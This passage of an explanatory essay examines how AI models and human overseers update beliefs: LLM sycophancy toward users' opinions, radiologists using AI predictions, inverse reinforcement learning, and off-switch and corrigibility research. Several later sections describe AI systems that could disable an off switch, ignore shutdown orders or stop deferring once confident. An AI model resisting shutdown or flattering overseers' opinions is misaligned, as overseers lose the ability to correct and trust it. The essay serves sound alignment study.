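| Model | Adding a third person's opinion | Attributing it to the user instead |
|---|---|---|
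| Llama 3.2 1B | 0.96 | 3.20 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.92 | 1.87 |
| Mistral 7B | 1.30 | 1.42 |
| Phi-4 14B | 1.20 | 1.22 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 1.38 | 1.08 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 1.09 | 1.07 |

The user effect was statistically significant for every model in the table, though small for the last two. For the smallest model, it was nearly as large as the effect of a passed check. Suppose such a model gives a probability of 2/3 that the work is sound, and the overseer remarks that it probably isn't. If the user effect is as strong in that direction, the model's reported probability falls to 0.385. The gap between model and overseer shrinks from 0.333 to about 0.05, which is less than the 0.081 that would remain after two net passes. Anyone looking only at the two probabilities would conclude that evidence had narrowed the gap, although the overseer had only stated an opinion.

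The control isn't perfect. Atwell and colleagues acknowledge that mentioning a third person who favours an outcome may hint that the user favours it too. If so, the first column includes some sycophancy. A well-informed model might also show a user effect for good reasons, because a user's view sometimes deserves more weight than a stranger's. For example, an overseer with years of experience of the coding agent knows more about it than a person identified only by a first name.

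Sycophancy can also make a model's updating look better. Adding the user's opinion increased GPT-4o-mini's error by about 0.10 where the model had already updated too much, and reduced it by about 0.10 where the model had updated too little. The error barely changed over all cases, so an average alone would not have shown either effect.

Atwell and colleagues trained Llama 3.2 1B to give posteriors that followed from its own priors and likelihoods, whether or not the question mentioned an opinion. One version of the training cut the factor for the user from 3.20 to 1.13 but raised the factor for a third person from 0.96 to 1.93, so the model had become more likely to follow anyone's opinion. The combined factor fell only from 3.2 to 2.2 when the researchers asked each question once, and it rose from 1.7 to 2.2 when they sampled five answers. A second version, which rewarded the more Bayesian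 of two candidate answers, reduced the combined effect in both cases, but it left a factor of 1.50 for the user when they asked once.

Conversation itself may add to the problem. Samanta and colleagues gave models accounts of personal disputes, either to read passively or in conversation with the person telling the story. The models favoured that person more in conversation, although the evidence was the same.

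One precaution is to collect the model's prior and posterior in a single conversation and to keep one's own opinion back until the end.

### Giving people and models the same evidence

These experiments mostly compare a model's updates with Bayes' rule, using likelihoods that the researchers supply, as in ProteinWorld, or the model's own, as in Imran and colleagues' work. In a real review, the person and the model each have their own likelihoods, so the experiments don't settle whether the two would come to agree.

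For instance, suppose the overseer starts with a probability of 1/3 and multiplies its odds by 4 for each passed check. The model starts at 2/3 but thinks the checks are weak, so it multiplies its odds by only 1.5. After two net passes, the overseer is at 0.889 and the model at 0.818, so the overseer is now more confident than the model. After five, the overseer is at 0.998 and the model at 0.938. Both have applied Bayes' rule correctly, and both would get a perfect score on a benchmark that judged each against its own likelihoods. If they were also unsure what the checks measured, the argument of Acemoglu and colleagues would apply and the gap might never close.

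In a better test, researchers would give people and models the same log, ask each for a prior and for the strength of each piece of evidence, and record both posteriors as the log grew. They could then trace the final gap between the posteriors to different priors, different likelihoods or faulty updating. The coin task in BayesBench would suit this well, since Samanta and colleagues adapted it from a 1960s psychology experiment in which people judged which of two bags a series of poker chips came from.

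Some studies compare people with models, as Bazigaran and Sohn did with their number game. According to Atwell and colleagues, Qiu and colleagues found that language models' updates were further from Bayes' rule than people's. Tsvilodub and colleagues cite two papers from 2026 with seemingly conflicting titles. Kamath and colleagues' title states that people and language models diverge on probabilistic inferences, while Guiomar and colleagues' title states that reasoning aligns models with human inference. Both claims could be true if the divergence comes mainly from models that answer without reasoning, as it did in ProteinWorld.

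A model's distance from Bayes' rule is also a poor measure of its distance from a person. If a person's log odds move half as far as the evidence warrants and a model's move twice as far as it warrants, the model's move four times as far as the person's. Training the model to be exactly Bayesian would reduce that ratio to two, but the remaining difference would depend on how the person updates.

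## Do human overseers update as the theorems assume?

The best-known evidence that people don't update this way comes from an experiment on capital punishment. Lord, Ross and Lepper (1979), in *Biased Assimilation and Attitude Polarization*, picked 24 supporters and 24 opponents of the death penalty from a survey of 151 Stanford undergraduates. All 48 read about two invented studies, one finding that the death penalty deters murder and the other that it doesn't. For each study, the students read the result, then the methods, some criticisms and the replies. They used a scale from −8 to 8 to rate how far their opinions had moved.

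By the end, supporters reported having moved 1.5 points further in favour, on average, and opponents 1.7 points further against. Each group thought the study that agreed with it was better conducted. The split came mostly from the details of the studies. After reading only a study's result, both groups reported moving towards that result.

Lord and colleagues objected to the students using evidence they had already discounted to strengthen the belief behind the discount. They didn't blame the students for trusting the study that agreed with them more, since anyone would be suspicious of a report that herbs cure cancer. In the spot-check example, a pass and a fail should cancel out. But if a reviewer who already thinks the work is sound multiplies the odds on soundness by 4 for the pass and divides them by only 2 for the fail, the odds double.

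### When moving apart is correct

Nielsen and Stewart's condition shows that the same evidence can make two Bayesians' beliefs diverge. Jern, Chang and Kemp (2014), in *Belief polarization is not always irrational*, worked out how this could have happened in the death penalty study. Two people can agree about what determines studies' results, and their beliefs can still diverge if they hold different priors about some third factor that also affects those results.

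In one of the paper's examples, Alice thinks there is an 80% chance that the death penalty deters murder, and an 80% chance that most experts believe it doesn't. Bob thinks there is a 20% chance that it deters murder, and an 80% chance that most experts believe it does. They agree that a study finds the truth 90% of the time if the experts are right, but is no better than a coin toss if the experts are wrong, because of their bias. Two studies then conflict 18% of the time if the experts are right and 50% of the time if they are wrong, so a conflict is evidence that the experts are wrong. Because Alice thinks the experts probably don't believe in deterrence, a conflict raises her probability of deterrence from 80% to 88%, while Bob, who thinks they probably do, lowers his from 20% to 12%.

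Jern and colleagues claim only that the 1979 results can't rule out this kind of reasoning, because nobody recorded what the students assumed. To control the assumptions, they ran their own experiment with 417 people. Participants saw a chart of how common four diseases were, judged which of two classes a patient's disease belonged to, and then saw two conflicting test results. For some participants, Bayes' rule implied they should become more certain of their first judgement. When the researchers also asked these people which test was more likely to be right, 43% became more certain, compared with 22% in a control group for whom the tests should have changed nothing. Without that question, the most common response was to become less certain. People's priors therefore influenced their updates in roughly the right way, but many people still moved in the wrong direction.

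The political scientist Bullock (2009) argued that disagreement among partisans is never clear evidence of bias, because learning need not bring Bayesians into agreement. Bullock (2007) had already pointed out that if Bayes' rule is consistent with so many ways of thinking, it is a weak standard of rationality.

However, a Bayesian can't expect their own belief to move in a particular direction on average. In the earlier coin-toss example, the two parties knew they would end up far apart, but neither knew which way their own belief would move. In *Rational Polarization*, Dorst argues that people often can predict the direction, and that no background beliefs make this consistent with standard Bayesian assumptions. Dorst concludes that those assumptions are wrong and that the people may be rational.

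### What later experiments measured

In *Does Counter-Attitudinal Information Cause Backlash?*, Guess and Coppock (2020) repeated the death penalty experiment with 118 people and got much the same result. Supporters reported moving 2.6 points in favour and opponents 3.1 points against. But the design has no control group and relies on people's own reports of how much their attitudes changed. Miller, McHoskey and colleagues (1993) also found polarization in reported attitude change, but according to Guess and Coppock, no replication that measured attitudes before and after has found it.

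Guess and Coppock also randomly assigned people to read different combinations of studies for and against deterrence. The figures in *Errata On Guess and Coppock (2020)* imply that replacing two studies against deterrence with two in favour would raise support for the death penalty by 0.68 points on a seven-point scale among supporters and by 0.23 among opponents. The effects among opponents were not statistically significant, but they showed no sign of backlash. Experiments on gun control and the minimum wage led to the same conclusion. Guess and Coppock acknowledge that these are average effects, so some individuals may still move away from the evidence.

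Deanna Kuhn and Joseph Lao, in *Effects of Evidence on Attitudes* (1996), concluded that polarization after mixed evidence is real but infrequent. They distinguished people who move from a moderate position to an extreme one from people who start neutral and adopt a moderate one. *Change My View?* presents polls from 2018 as a case of diverging opinions. After Christine Blasey Ford and Brett Kavanaugh testified to the US Senate, the share of people who believed Ford rose from 32% to 45%, and the share who believed Kavanaugh rose from 26% to 33%. The undecided share fell from 42% to 22%, so the polls may partly reflect undecided people making up their minds.

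These experiments suggest that an overseer who sees a bad test result will usually become less confident in the work, whatever they thought before. That doesn't guarantee agreement, since two people can change their views in the same direction and still disagree as much as they did.

### Radiologists with an AI's opinion

An overseer working with an AI model also receives the model's judgement and has to combine it with their own. In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, the economists Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026) studied how 227 professional radiologists did this with chest X-rays. Each radiologist read some X-rays with no other information, some with an AI's probabilities that various conditions were present, some with the patient's clinical history, and some with both. The 324 cases came from Stanford's hospital system. Definitive tests don't exist for many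 of the conditions, so the researchers judged accuracy against the average opinion of five specialists.

Some of the radiologists read the same cases with and without the AI, which allowed a direct comparison of their beliefs. One group of 33 saw every patient under all four conditions, with at least two weeks between readings so that they would forget the AI's earlier prediction.

The AI was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists. When they could see its predictions, the average distance between their probabilities and the AI's shrank by 18.3%, but their accuracy did not improve significantly on average. The predictions improved accuracy when the AI gave a condition a very low probability, and reduced it when the AI's prediction was uncertain. They also helped radiologists who were unsure, but reduced the accuracy of those who had been confident that a condition was absent. Access to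 clinical histories, which the AI never saw, did improve the radiologists' accuracy.

A Bayesian who understood the AI could not do worse on average by seeing its predictions. To find out what went wrong, Agarwal and colleagues fitted a version of Bayes' rule with adjustable weights:

$$\ln(\text{odds with AI}) = b \, \ln(\text{likelihood ratio of the AI's prediction}) + d \, \ln(\text{odds without AI})$$

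For a Bayesian, $b$ and $d$ are both 1, and the likelihood ratio measures only what the prediction adds to what the person already knows. The radiologists' $d$ was close to 1 and their $b$ was smaller, so they gave the AI too little weight. They also treated its prediction as independent of their own reading, although both came largely from the same X-ray.

The harm came from ignoring the overlap, and underweighting can't explain it. A radiologist whose only mistake was moving too little towards the AI would change fewer decisions than a Bayesian, but every change would be correct.

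### Counting the same evidence twice

The spot-check example shows how this happens. Suppose the overseer starts with a 1/3 probability of soundness and sees two passed checks, which raise the odds from 1/2 to 8. The model has seen the same two passes and a failed check that the overseer hasn't seen. It reports that its evidence favours soundness by a factor of 4, because the fail cancels one of the passes.

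The overseer already knows about the two passes, so the only new information in the report is the fail, which should lower the odds from 8:1 to 2:1. An overseer who treats the whole report as independent evidence instead multiplies the odds by 4, raising them to 32:1.

| What the overseer does with the report | Odds | Probability that the work is sound |
|---|---|---|
| Ignores it | 8 | 0.889 |
| Counts only the new evidence | 2 | 0.667 |
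| Treats it as independent | 32 | 0.970 |
| Treats it as independent but gives it half weight | 16 | 0.941 |

The model's report contained bad news, yet it made the overseer more confident. If the firm accepts work above 0.9, the overseer now approves a batch they would have rejected without the report. Giving the report half weight, as in the last row, reduces the error but doesn't reverse it. An overseer who stopped underweighting the model without learning to allow for the overlap would therefore do worse.

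The overseer could avoid the mistake if the model reported the evidence that only it had seen. Given only the factor of 4, the overseer has to know which checks the model read and work backwards from it.

Agarwal and colleagues conclude that, as long as radiologists make these errors, most cases should go either to a radiologist without the AI or to the AI alone. If radiologists combined the information correctly, many more cases should go to a radiologist who can see the AI's prediction.

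### Who gains, and what changes with practice

*Revisiting the ABCs of Working with AI* (Martin, 2026) reanalysed the data on all 227 radiologists, using 15 diagnostic judgements rather than the two in Agarwal and colleagues' main results. Accuracy was 90.09% without the AI and 90.61% with it, which is about five fewer errors per thousand judgements.

Among radiologists who were equally well calibrated, meaning that their average confidence was equally close to their actual accuracy, the gain was 0.69 percentage points smaller for those who were one standard deviation more accurate without the AI. Among equally accurate radiologists, the gain was 0.49 points larger for those who were one standard deviation better calibrated. It makes sense that people who know how often they are wrong would be better at deciding when to defer. But these are associations, and the one for calibration was no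 longer statistically significant when Martin used a finer measure of calibration.

Experience with a system also changes how people treat it. *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology* (Goldsmith-Pinkham, Tan and Zentefis, 2026) followed 389 radiologists through 117,063 scans as a hospital system introduced an AI that detects blood clots in the lungs. Radiologists rejected 30% of the clots the AI reported in the first year, but only 12% by the second. They may have learned from later cases that the AI was usually right, or they may have become used to deferring to it. Patient mortality stayed roughly the same, but it is too coarse a measure to distinguish between these explanations. Even after years of use, some radiologists still rejected half of the AI's positive findings, while others accepted nearly all of them.

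### Recommendations from an unknown source

The radiologists saw probabilities and received training on how the AI performed. People often get only a verdict. Kovach, Martin and Tserenjigmid (2026), in *Learning from an Unknown DGP*, showed 377 US residents 160 photographs of faces and asked for the probability that each person was over 21. Participants then saw an AI's verdict, either "More likely Over 21" or "More likely Under 21", and could revise their answer. This produced 60,252 pairs of beliefs. About half the participants knew nothing about the AI. The researchers told the rest that it was right about 76% of the time overall, 83% for people over 21 and 70% for people under 21.

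Those rates let us compare the average answers with Bayes' rule. When the AI says "over", the odds should rise by a factor of 0.83/0.30, or about 2.8. The last column of the table assumes the recommendation is independent of the participant's own impression, which is only roughly true because both depend on the same photograph.

| First answer | AI's recommendation | Revised answer | Bayes' rule |
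|---|---|---|---|
| 0.025 | Over 21 | 0.318 | 0.066 |
| About 0.45 | Over 21 | About 0.53 | 0.69 |
| 0.976 | Under 21 | 0.776 | 0.908 |

Participants moved too far when the AI's verdict contradicted a confident answer and not far enough when they were unsure. They also largely ignored agreement. When their first estimate of the probability that a person was over 21 was above about 0.62 and the AI's verdict was "over", they didn't move on average, although Bayes' rule would raise an estimate of 0.70 to 0.87. They seem to have treated the verdict as a condition their answer had to meet, and so saw no reason to change an answer that already met it. This pattern was clear in the averages, but fewer than half of the participants showed a definite cut-off.

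Overconfidence may explain some of the large changes. People's first answers were on the right side of 50% only 62% of the time, so someone who had answered 0.025 had good reason to move away from it. Their revised answers were on the right side 66% of the time, compared with 76% for the AI alone. Knowing the AI's accuracy made almost no difference to how people updated.

The weighted version of Bayes' rule that Agarwal and colleagues used fitted these answers less well than two rules designed for sources whose reliability is unknown. How people combine an AI's judgement with their own may therefore depend on whether they see a probability or a verdict. In the spot-check example, an overseer whose probability is 2/3 might not change it after hearing only that the work is "more likely sound", even if the model had strong evidence.

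### What arguments add

A model can also argue for its view. *Change My View?* examines human arguments in a Reddit forum where people post an opinion, invite others to challenge it, and award a badge to replies that change their mind. The researchers used language models to label the strategies in each reply and estimated how each strategy was related to winning a badge.

Conceding points had the largest positive coefficient (0.86), followed by building empathy (0.39). The coefficients were negative for using logic and evidence (−0.16), challenging the poster's assumptions (−0.37) and changing the subject (−0.48). The paper suggests a Bayesian explanation, in which a direct challenge brings up the background beliefs on which the two sides differ, while a concession helps them agree on how to read the evidence that follows.

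The data can't establish this because nobody assigned the strategies at random. People may have used more evidence in arguments that were already hard to win. The label for logic and evidence also covers replies that only mention some evidence. Forum users chose to have their views challenged, so they may be easier to persuade than most people. Still, if concessions and empathy do persuade, a model trained to win approval could learn to use them whether or not it was right. An overseer's change of mind would then be weak evidence that the model's argument was good.

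### Mistakes that training could correct

Training or better displays could shrink a gap that comes from a mistake in updating, but not one that comes from different priors or likelihoods. Suppose an overseer starts with a probability of 1/3 that the work is sound, sees five net passes and ends at 0.941, while the model is at 0.9995. The overseer may agree that each pass should multiply the odds by 4 but count it as only 2. Training, or a display that does the arithmetic, would then bring the overseer to 0.998. Alternatively, the overseer may believe that sound work passes two thirds of checks and unsound work one third. Given those beliefs, a factor of 2 and a result of 0.941 are correct. Training in Bayes' rule would not change the result, and a display that used a factor of 4 would only replace the overseer's judgement with the model's. Asking the overseer how often sound and unsound work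 pass would show which case applies.

Agarwal and colleagues leave open whether the radiologists updated badly or updated correctly from mistaken beliefs about the AI. Either way, past cases can show how much the AI's reading overlaps with a radiologist's, so training could in principle correct the error.

Ordinary instruction may not be enough to fix even correctable mistakes. The radiologists still made both errors after studying the AI's performance and seeing 50 examples of its output.

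Another option is to combine the two judgements with a formula. Agarwal and colleagues did this with the radiologists' unaided probabilities and the AI's, and the result was more accurate than the AI alone. But the formula needs past cases with accepted answers, and overseers who expected it to discount their opinion might exaggerate that opinion.

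## Can evidence about human behaviour settle what people want?

An overseer and a model can disagree about what the overseer wants as well as about whether the work is sound. The overseer usually knows more about what they want, so the evidence is mainly needed to correct the model. Developers can't write down everything people care about, so value learning relies on evidence from people's behaviour. A model can learn a lot from this evidence, but only if it starts with suitable assumptions about how people choose, and observing people's choices isn't enough to test all of those assumptions.

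### From choices to preferences

A reward function assigns a number to each outcome according to how much a person values it. Inverse reinforcement learning infers this function from the person's behaviour. The Bayesian version uses the same rule as the spot checks:

$$P(R \mid \text{choices}) \;\propto\; P(\text{choices} \mid R)\, P(R)$$

The prior $P(R)$ covers the preferences a person might have. The likelihood comes from a model of how people with those preferences choose. In one common model, Boltzmann rationality, people make mistakes but are more likely to pick better options:

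$$P(c \mid R, C) = \frac{e^{\beta R(c)}}{\sum_{c' \in C} e^{\beta R(c')}}$$

Here $C$ is the set of options, and a higher $\beta$ means fewer mistakes.

Suppose the coding agent offers the overseer two versions of each change, one quick to ship and one thoroughly tested. The model is unsure whether the overseer cares more about speed or reliability. If $\beta$ is 1 and the overseer values the preferred version 1.39 more than the other, they pick it 80% of the time. Each choice of the tested version then multiplies the model's odds on reliability by 4, just as a passed check did for soundness.

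### A game with a shared prior

*Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) models value learning as a game between a human, who knows the reward function, and a robot, which doesn't. Both score according to that function, so the robot has a reason to learn it and the human has a reason to teach it. They also share a prior over possible reward functions. The paper proves that in an optimal pair of strategies, the robot needs to track only the current situation and its posterior over those functions.

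In one example, the human makes two items, each a paperclip or a staple, and the robot then makes either 90 of one kind or 50 of each. A paperclip is worth $\theta$ to the human and a staple is worth $1-\theta$, where every $\theta$ between 0 and 1 is equally likely. A human with $\theta = 0.49$ slightly prefers staples and would make two of them if working alone. If they did that here, the robot would make 90 staples, worth 45.9. If they make one of each instead, their own two items are worth 0.02 less, but the robot makes 50 of each, worth 50.

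This signal works because the human knows how the robot will interpret it. Suppose the robot's prior put 90% on people with $\theta = 0.9$ and 10% on people with $\theta = 0.1$. Both groups would be equally unlikely to make one of each, so seeing the human do so would leave the robot's average estimate at 0.82. The robot would then make 90 paperclips, worth only 44.1 to this human. Optimal play is guaranteed only on average over the preferences in the shared prior, so the game assumes that the parties already agree about which preferences are likely.

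People may also not teach in the way a robot expects. Milli and Dragan (2019), in *Literal or Pedagogic Human?*, describe a robot that watches someone walk on a pavement and has to infer whether walking on the grass is allowed. If the grass is allowed, a person who isn't trying to teach takes either route equally often, so seeing them on the pavement only doubles the odds that the grass is off limits. A person who is trying to teach would walk on the grass if it were allowed, to show the robot that it was. A robot that expects teaching therefore becomes certain that the grass is off limits, even if the person just happened to use the pavement.

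Milli and Dragan prove that a robot that wrongly assumes a person is trying to teach it never does better than one that fails to notice when a person is. They also used data from 60 people to test a robot that expected teaching and one that didn't. The robot that didn't expect teaching did slightly better even with people who were trying to teach, though the difference was not significant. Predicting people's behaviour more accurately didn't necessarily lead to better inferences about what they wanted.

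### Opposite preferences, same choices

A more basic problem remains even if a model can predict everything a person will do. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, split a person into a reward function $R$ and a planner $p$, which turns the reward function into behaviour. The planner includes all the person's skills and biases. For any planner there is an opposite one, $-p$, which does with $R$ whatever $p$ would do with $-R$. It follows that

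$$(-p)(-R) = p(R)$$

A competent overseer who wants reliable code will approve exactly the same patches as a perverse one who wants unreliable code but always chooses badly by that standard. Every observation therefore has a likelihood ratio of 1, so a model can't use the record to tell which overseer it has. A model with prior odds of 9 to 1 in favour of the competent overseer will still have those odds after a million approvals, and a model that starts at 1 to 9 will stay there. The first would help the overseer and the second would sabotage the code, even though both have seen the same record.

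Researchers already knew that behaviour leaves some ambiguity about rewards, but much of it is manageable. Doubling every reward doesn't change what a person should do, and watching someone act optimally in many environments can resolve other ambiguities. The ambiguity that Armstrong and Mindermann describe doesn't go away with more environments, because the two accounts predict the same behaviour in all of them.

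A preference for simple explanations does not rule out the perverse overseer, because turning the competent account into the perverse one takes only two minus signs. If that adds three bits to the description, and each bit halves the prior probability, the odds favour the competent overseer by 8 to 1, and more evidence about behaviour does not improve them. Some accounts are simpler than either. The overseer might want nothing and just behave this way, or might value exactly what they do and so never make a mistake. These accounts need little more than a description of the behaviour. An account that separates preferences from mistakes needs more information, so a simplicity prior tends to count against it. Armstrong and Mindermann's argument is partly informal, since the length of a description depends on the programming language.

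In practice nobody would take the idea of a perverse overseer seriously. Armstrong and Mindermann agree that people often judge one another's irrationality similarly, and conclude that people must share "normative assumptions" that can't be learned from observation alone. A developer could build in the assumption that people are mostly competent, but this wouldn't settle less extreme cases. Suppose the overseer approves untested patches late on Fridays. They may care about finishing the week's work, or they may be too tired to notice that the tests are missing. A helpful model would speed up the approvals in the first case and insist on tests in the second. Asking the overseer on Monday helps only if the model assumes that Monday's answer counts for more than Friday's approvals.

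### Which mistakes about choice are harmless

A model can be right that people are mostly competent but wrong about the details of how they choose. Berk showed that when a model is misspecified, more data leads to the best hypothesis under consideration, which may still be a bad one. Skalse and Abate (2023), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, worked out which errors still allow a learner with unlimited data to infer what people want.

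The answer depends on how the learner assumes people choose. If it assumes that they always choose optimally, any error in that assumption can mislead it. A learner that assumes Boltzmann rationality can tolerate much more error. It still finds the best behaviour if the person takes every action sometimes and the best ones most often, whatever the exact pattern of mistakes. To correctly rank all possible ways of behaving, however, it can be wrong only about $\beta$. For example, if it assumes $\beta$ is 1 when it is really 2, it will think every difference in value is twice as large as it is, but the ranking will be unchanged.

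None of the standard models is robust to errors about how much people discount the future or about the results of their actions. Suppose the overseer can have a quick patch now or a thorough one in two weeks, and each week's delay halves a patch's value to them. They take the quick patch, even though they would value the thorough one three times as highly if both were ready. An AI model that assumes a discount of 10% a week will conclude that the thorough patch is worth at most 1.23 times as much as the quick one. It may recommend the quick patch even when both are available immediately.

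These results require the learned reward function to be exactly right about the best behaviour or the ranking. The 2023 paper suggested that small errors about discounting might do only small damage. But in a follow-up, *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, Skalse and Abate (2024) measured how far apart reward functions are and found that very mild misspecification can cause very large errors in the inferred reward function.

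### Options the person never considered

The Boltzmann formula also needs the set of options $C$, and a model may be wrong about what the person could have chosen. *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (Freedman, Shah and Dragan, 2020) gives the example of a shopper who buys expensive peanuts in flashy packaging because they didn't notice the cheaper pack. A robot that assumes the shopper compared both packs will infer that the shopper likes paying more for fewer peanuts.

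Suppose the robot starts with odds of 9 to 1 that the shopper prefers good value, and thinks people pick their preferred pack 90% of the time. Each purchase of the flashy pack then multiplies the odds against good value by 9, so after three purchases the odds are 81 to 1 against. If the robot had known that the shopper saw only one pack, the likelihood ratio would have been 1 and the purchases would not have changed the odds.

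Freedman and colleagues simulated robots that inferred what a person wanted from the person's route across a grid with patches of lava, but were wrong about which routes the person could have chosen. These errors were harmless on average if the person would pick the same route from the real options as from the assumed ones, and if robots assumed too few options as often as too many. The benefit of assuming too many then balanced the harm from assuming too few. Robots tended to become overconfident about what the person wanted when they assumed too few options, and underconfident when they assumed too many.

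The worst errors occurred when the person couldn't take the best route and the robot's list omitted some of the routes they could take. The average loss was then 2.06, compared with 0.23 when the list included every route the person had. In one case, the person chose the better of two bad routes, but it was longer and crossed more lava than any other route on the robot's list. The robot inferred that the person liked long routes and lava. Freedman and colleagues suggest erring towards a large set of options and checking unlikely ones with the person.

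These are older results from toy problems with simulated people. They show how value learning can fail, but they don't measure how often current models fail in these ways.

### Uncertainty as a reason to defer

A robot's mistakes about what people want matter less if people can stop it from acting on them. *The Off-Switch Game* (2016) argued that a robot has a reason to let people stop it if it is uncertain about what they want. Neth (2025), in *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed*, discusses an example from Stuart Russell, a computer scientist who helped develop off-switch games. A robot called Rob can book Alice an expensive hotel. Rob thinks the booking is worth between −40 and 60 to her, with every value equally likely, so booking has an expected value of 10. If Rob asks first, and Alice says yes exactly when she would benefit, the expected value rises to 18 because Rob avoids bookings that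 would leave her worse off.

Neth then supposes that Alice's answer is misleading with probability $\varepsilon$, because she is deceiving herself or Rob mishears her. Let $q$ be Rob's probability that the booking would harm Alice and $L$ the average loss if it does. Let $p$ and $G$ be the corresponding probability and average gain if it helps her. If booking looks worthwhile to begin with, Rob should defer only if

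$$\varepsilon < \frac{qL}{pG + qL}$$

| Rob's range for the value of booking | Chance that booking is wrong | Value of booking | Value of deferring if Alice is never misleading | Error rate above which Rob stops deferring |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −40 to 60 | 40% | 10 | 18 | 31% |
| −10 to 90 | 10% | 40 | 40.5 | 1.2% |
| −1 to 99 | 1% | 49 | 49.005 | 0.01% |
| 0 to 100 | 0% | 50 | 50 | 0% |

In the second row, if Alice's answers are misleading 2% of the time, Rob could still listen to her but would book the hotel whatever she said. Neth accepts that this can be sensible if Rob has a good prior. But the game was supposed to spare designers from specifying what people want, and specifying the right prior over what people want is probably just as hard.

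In *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, Carey (2017) gives an example in which the truth isn't among the possibilities a robot considers. The robot can take a safe action worth 1 or a risky one that is equally likely to be worth 2 or −50, and the human knows which. There is a 10% chance that a programming error has reversed a sign, so that the robot values the risky action at either 2 or 54. If so, it takes the risky action whatever the human advises and ignores any later instruction to shut down. In 5% of cases, the error is present and the action is worth −50, which lowers the average outcome by 2.5. Since no outcome is worth more than 2, no strategy gives the human a positive expected value.

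If the robot's code forces it to obey the shutdown instruction, the human can achieve an average of 0.9 by ordering the safe action and shutting down any robot that disobeys. But this protection fails if the robot can take a route that avoids the button. Giving the robot a large reward for shutting down makes it shut down even when it is working properly. A reward exactly equal to its expected loss from shutting down works if avoiding the button slightly lowers the robot's reward, but not if avoiding it slightly raises that reward.

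The earlier theorems don't cover these cases because they assume that the robot's posterior is correct. Carey adds that a wrong prior would cause the same problem. Testing whether the robot can predict people's choices doesn't solve this, because a robot that can't tell two actions apart may predict those choices perfectly and still take the wrong action. Carey would therefore prefer a small, carefully verified shutdown module that works even if the rest of the system is wrong.

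### Fully updated deference

Even without a programming error, a robot may stop deferring to people as it learns. It deferred because they knew something it didn't, so once it thinks it has nothing left to learn about what they want, their objections give it no information. This is the move from the top row of the table to the bottom one. Researchers call this the problem of fully updated deference. Astral Codex Ten's *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) describes it as a reply by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute to Russell's group. In its illustration, an AI plans to fill the universe with paperclips in people's favourite colour. The AI is unsure about the colour, so it has a reason to ask about that, but it never considers that people might not want paperclips.

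The online post *CIRL Corrigibility is Fragile* gives a milder example, in which an AI is convinced that someone loves vanilla ice cream. When they ask for chocolate, the AI may decide that they are embarrassed to admit to such plain tastes. Suppose the AI starts with a one-in-a-million probability that the person wants chocolate, and thinks someone who wants chocolate is four times as likely to ask for it as someone who wants vanilla. The request then raises the probability to about four in a million.

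Defenders of the approach reply that an AI that has learned people's preferences correctly has no need to be shut down, and that if it has learned them incorrectly, the fault lies in its prior or its model of how people choose, not in the updating. Critics can accept this and still object, since people want an off switch in case the prior is wrong. An AI that expects to become certain may also resist being shut down now, so that it can act on what it expects to learn. Defenders can answer that full certainty may be a long way off, and that a system might remain unsure for as long as people use it.

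Both sides depend on a prior that would lead to the right answer, but Armstrong and Mindermann's result implies that behaviour alone can't show whether a developer has found one. Uncertainty about what people want may not be enough to make an AI defer to them, either. According to *The Veto Variable* (2026), the researchers behind the off-switch game recognized that a robot that could get the same information elsewhere might prefer to disable its switch and learn it before deciding. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024) found further reasons for an AI to disable the switch when it and the human see different parts of the situation, and showed that a fully informed AI need never defer.

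### Modelling what the evaluator believes

Human feedback can also mislead a model when the person is wrong about what they are judging. In a 2017 experiment, evaluators watched a simulated robot hand that was supposed to grasp a ball. They sometimes approved when the hand was only between the ball and the camera. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (Lang and Forré, 2025) suggests working out what the evaluator believed had happened and applying the feedback to that. Here, the approval would count in favour of grasping the ball.

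Their human belief model has four parts: the features the person cares about, how strongly each feature is present in each possible behaviour, how strongly the person believes each feature is present in what they see, and which combinations of values the person might have. The true worth of a behaviour is the sum of the actual strengths of its features, each multiplied by the value the person places on that feature. The person's rating is the same sum with the believed strengths instead of the actual ones.

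In one of their examples, a reviewer judges blocks of code. The table shows the features the reviewer believes each block has. Suppose the reviewer assigns −5 to a vulnerability, −2 to a syntax error, 1 to simplicity and 3 to validity. These values produce the ratings in the last column.

| Block | Vulnerability | Syntax error | Simplicity | Validity | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
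| B | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 4 |
| C | 0 | 3 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| D | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 3 |

Block D contains a vulnerability that the reviewer missed. A learner that assumes the reviewer sees everything will infer from D's full 3 points for validity that vulnerabilities don't matter. A learner with the correct belief model can work out the other three values but will leave the value of a vulnerability undetermined, because −5 and 5 fit the ratings equally well.

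Lang and Forré call what remains undetermined the ambiguity. To find it, take every change to the person's values that would leave all the ratings the same, and see how that change would affect the true worth of each behaviour. With $\mathcal{E}$ for the map from values to ratings, $\Lambda$ for the map from values to true worth and $\mathcal{V}$ for the values considered possible, this is

$$\text{Amb} = \Lambda(\ker \mathcal{E} \cap \mathcal{V})$$

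where $\ker \mathcal{E}$ is the set of changes that leave every rating the same. A belief model is complete if the ambiguity is zero.

Adding one more block, valid code with a vulnerability that the reviewer notices, solves the problem in this example. The reviewer rates it −2, so a vulnerability must be worth −5. The learner can then calculate that D is also worth −2, although the reviewer rated it 3. It has learned the reviewer's values correctly without anyone correcting the mistaken rating.

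Nobody knows exactly which features a real reviewer uses. Lang and Forré therefore say that one belief model covers another if it can reproduce every combination of true worth and ratings that the other can. If a model covers the reviewer's real one and is complete, the learner can use it to find the right values. A broader model is more likely to cover the real one, but it leaves at least as much ambiguity as a narrower one. For example, a model can include a feature for helpful comments even if the reviewer ignores comments, but the learner then needs ratings that show the reviewer ignores them.

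Lang and Forré suggest building a covering model from the internal representations of a large AI model, from which a simple linear translation might recover the features people use. They don't test this proposal. It also requires the AI model to represent both what the code really does and the reviewer's mistakes, such as the missed vulnerability.

### What could supply the missing information

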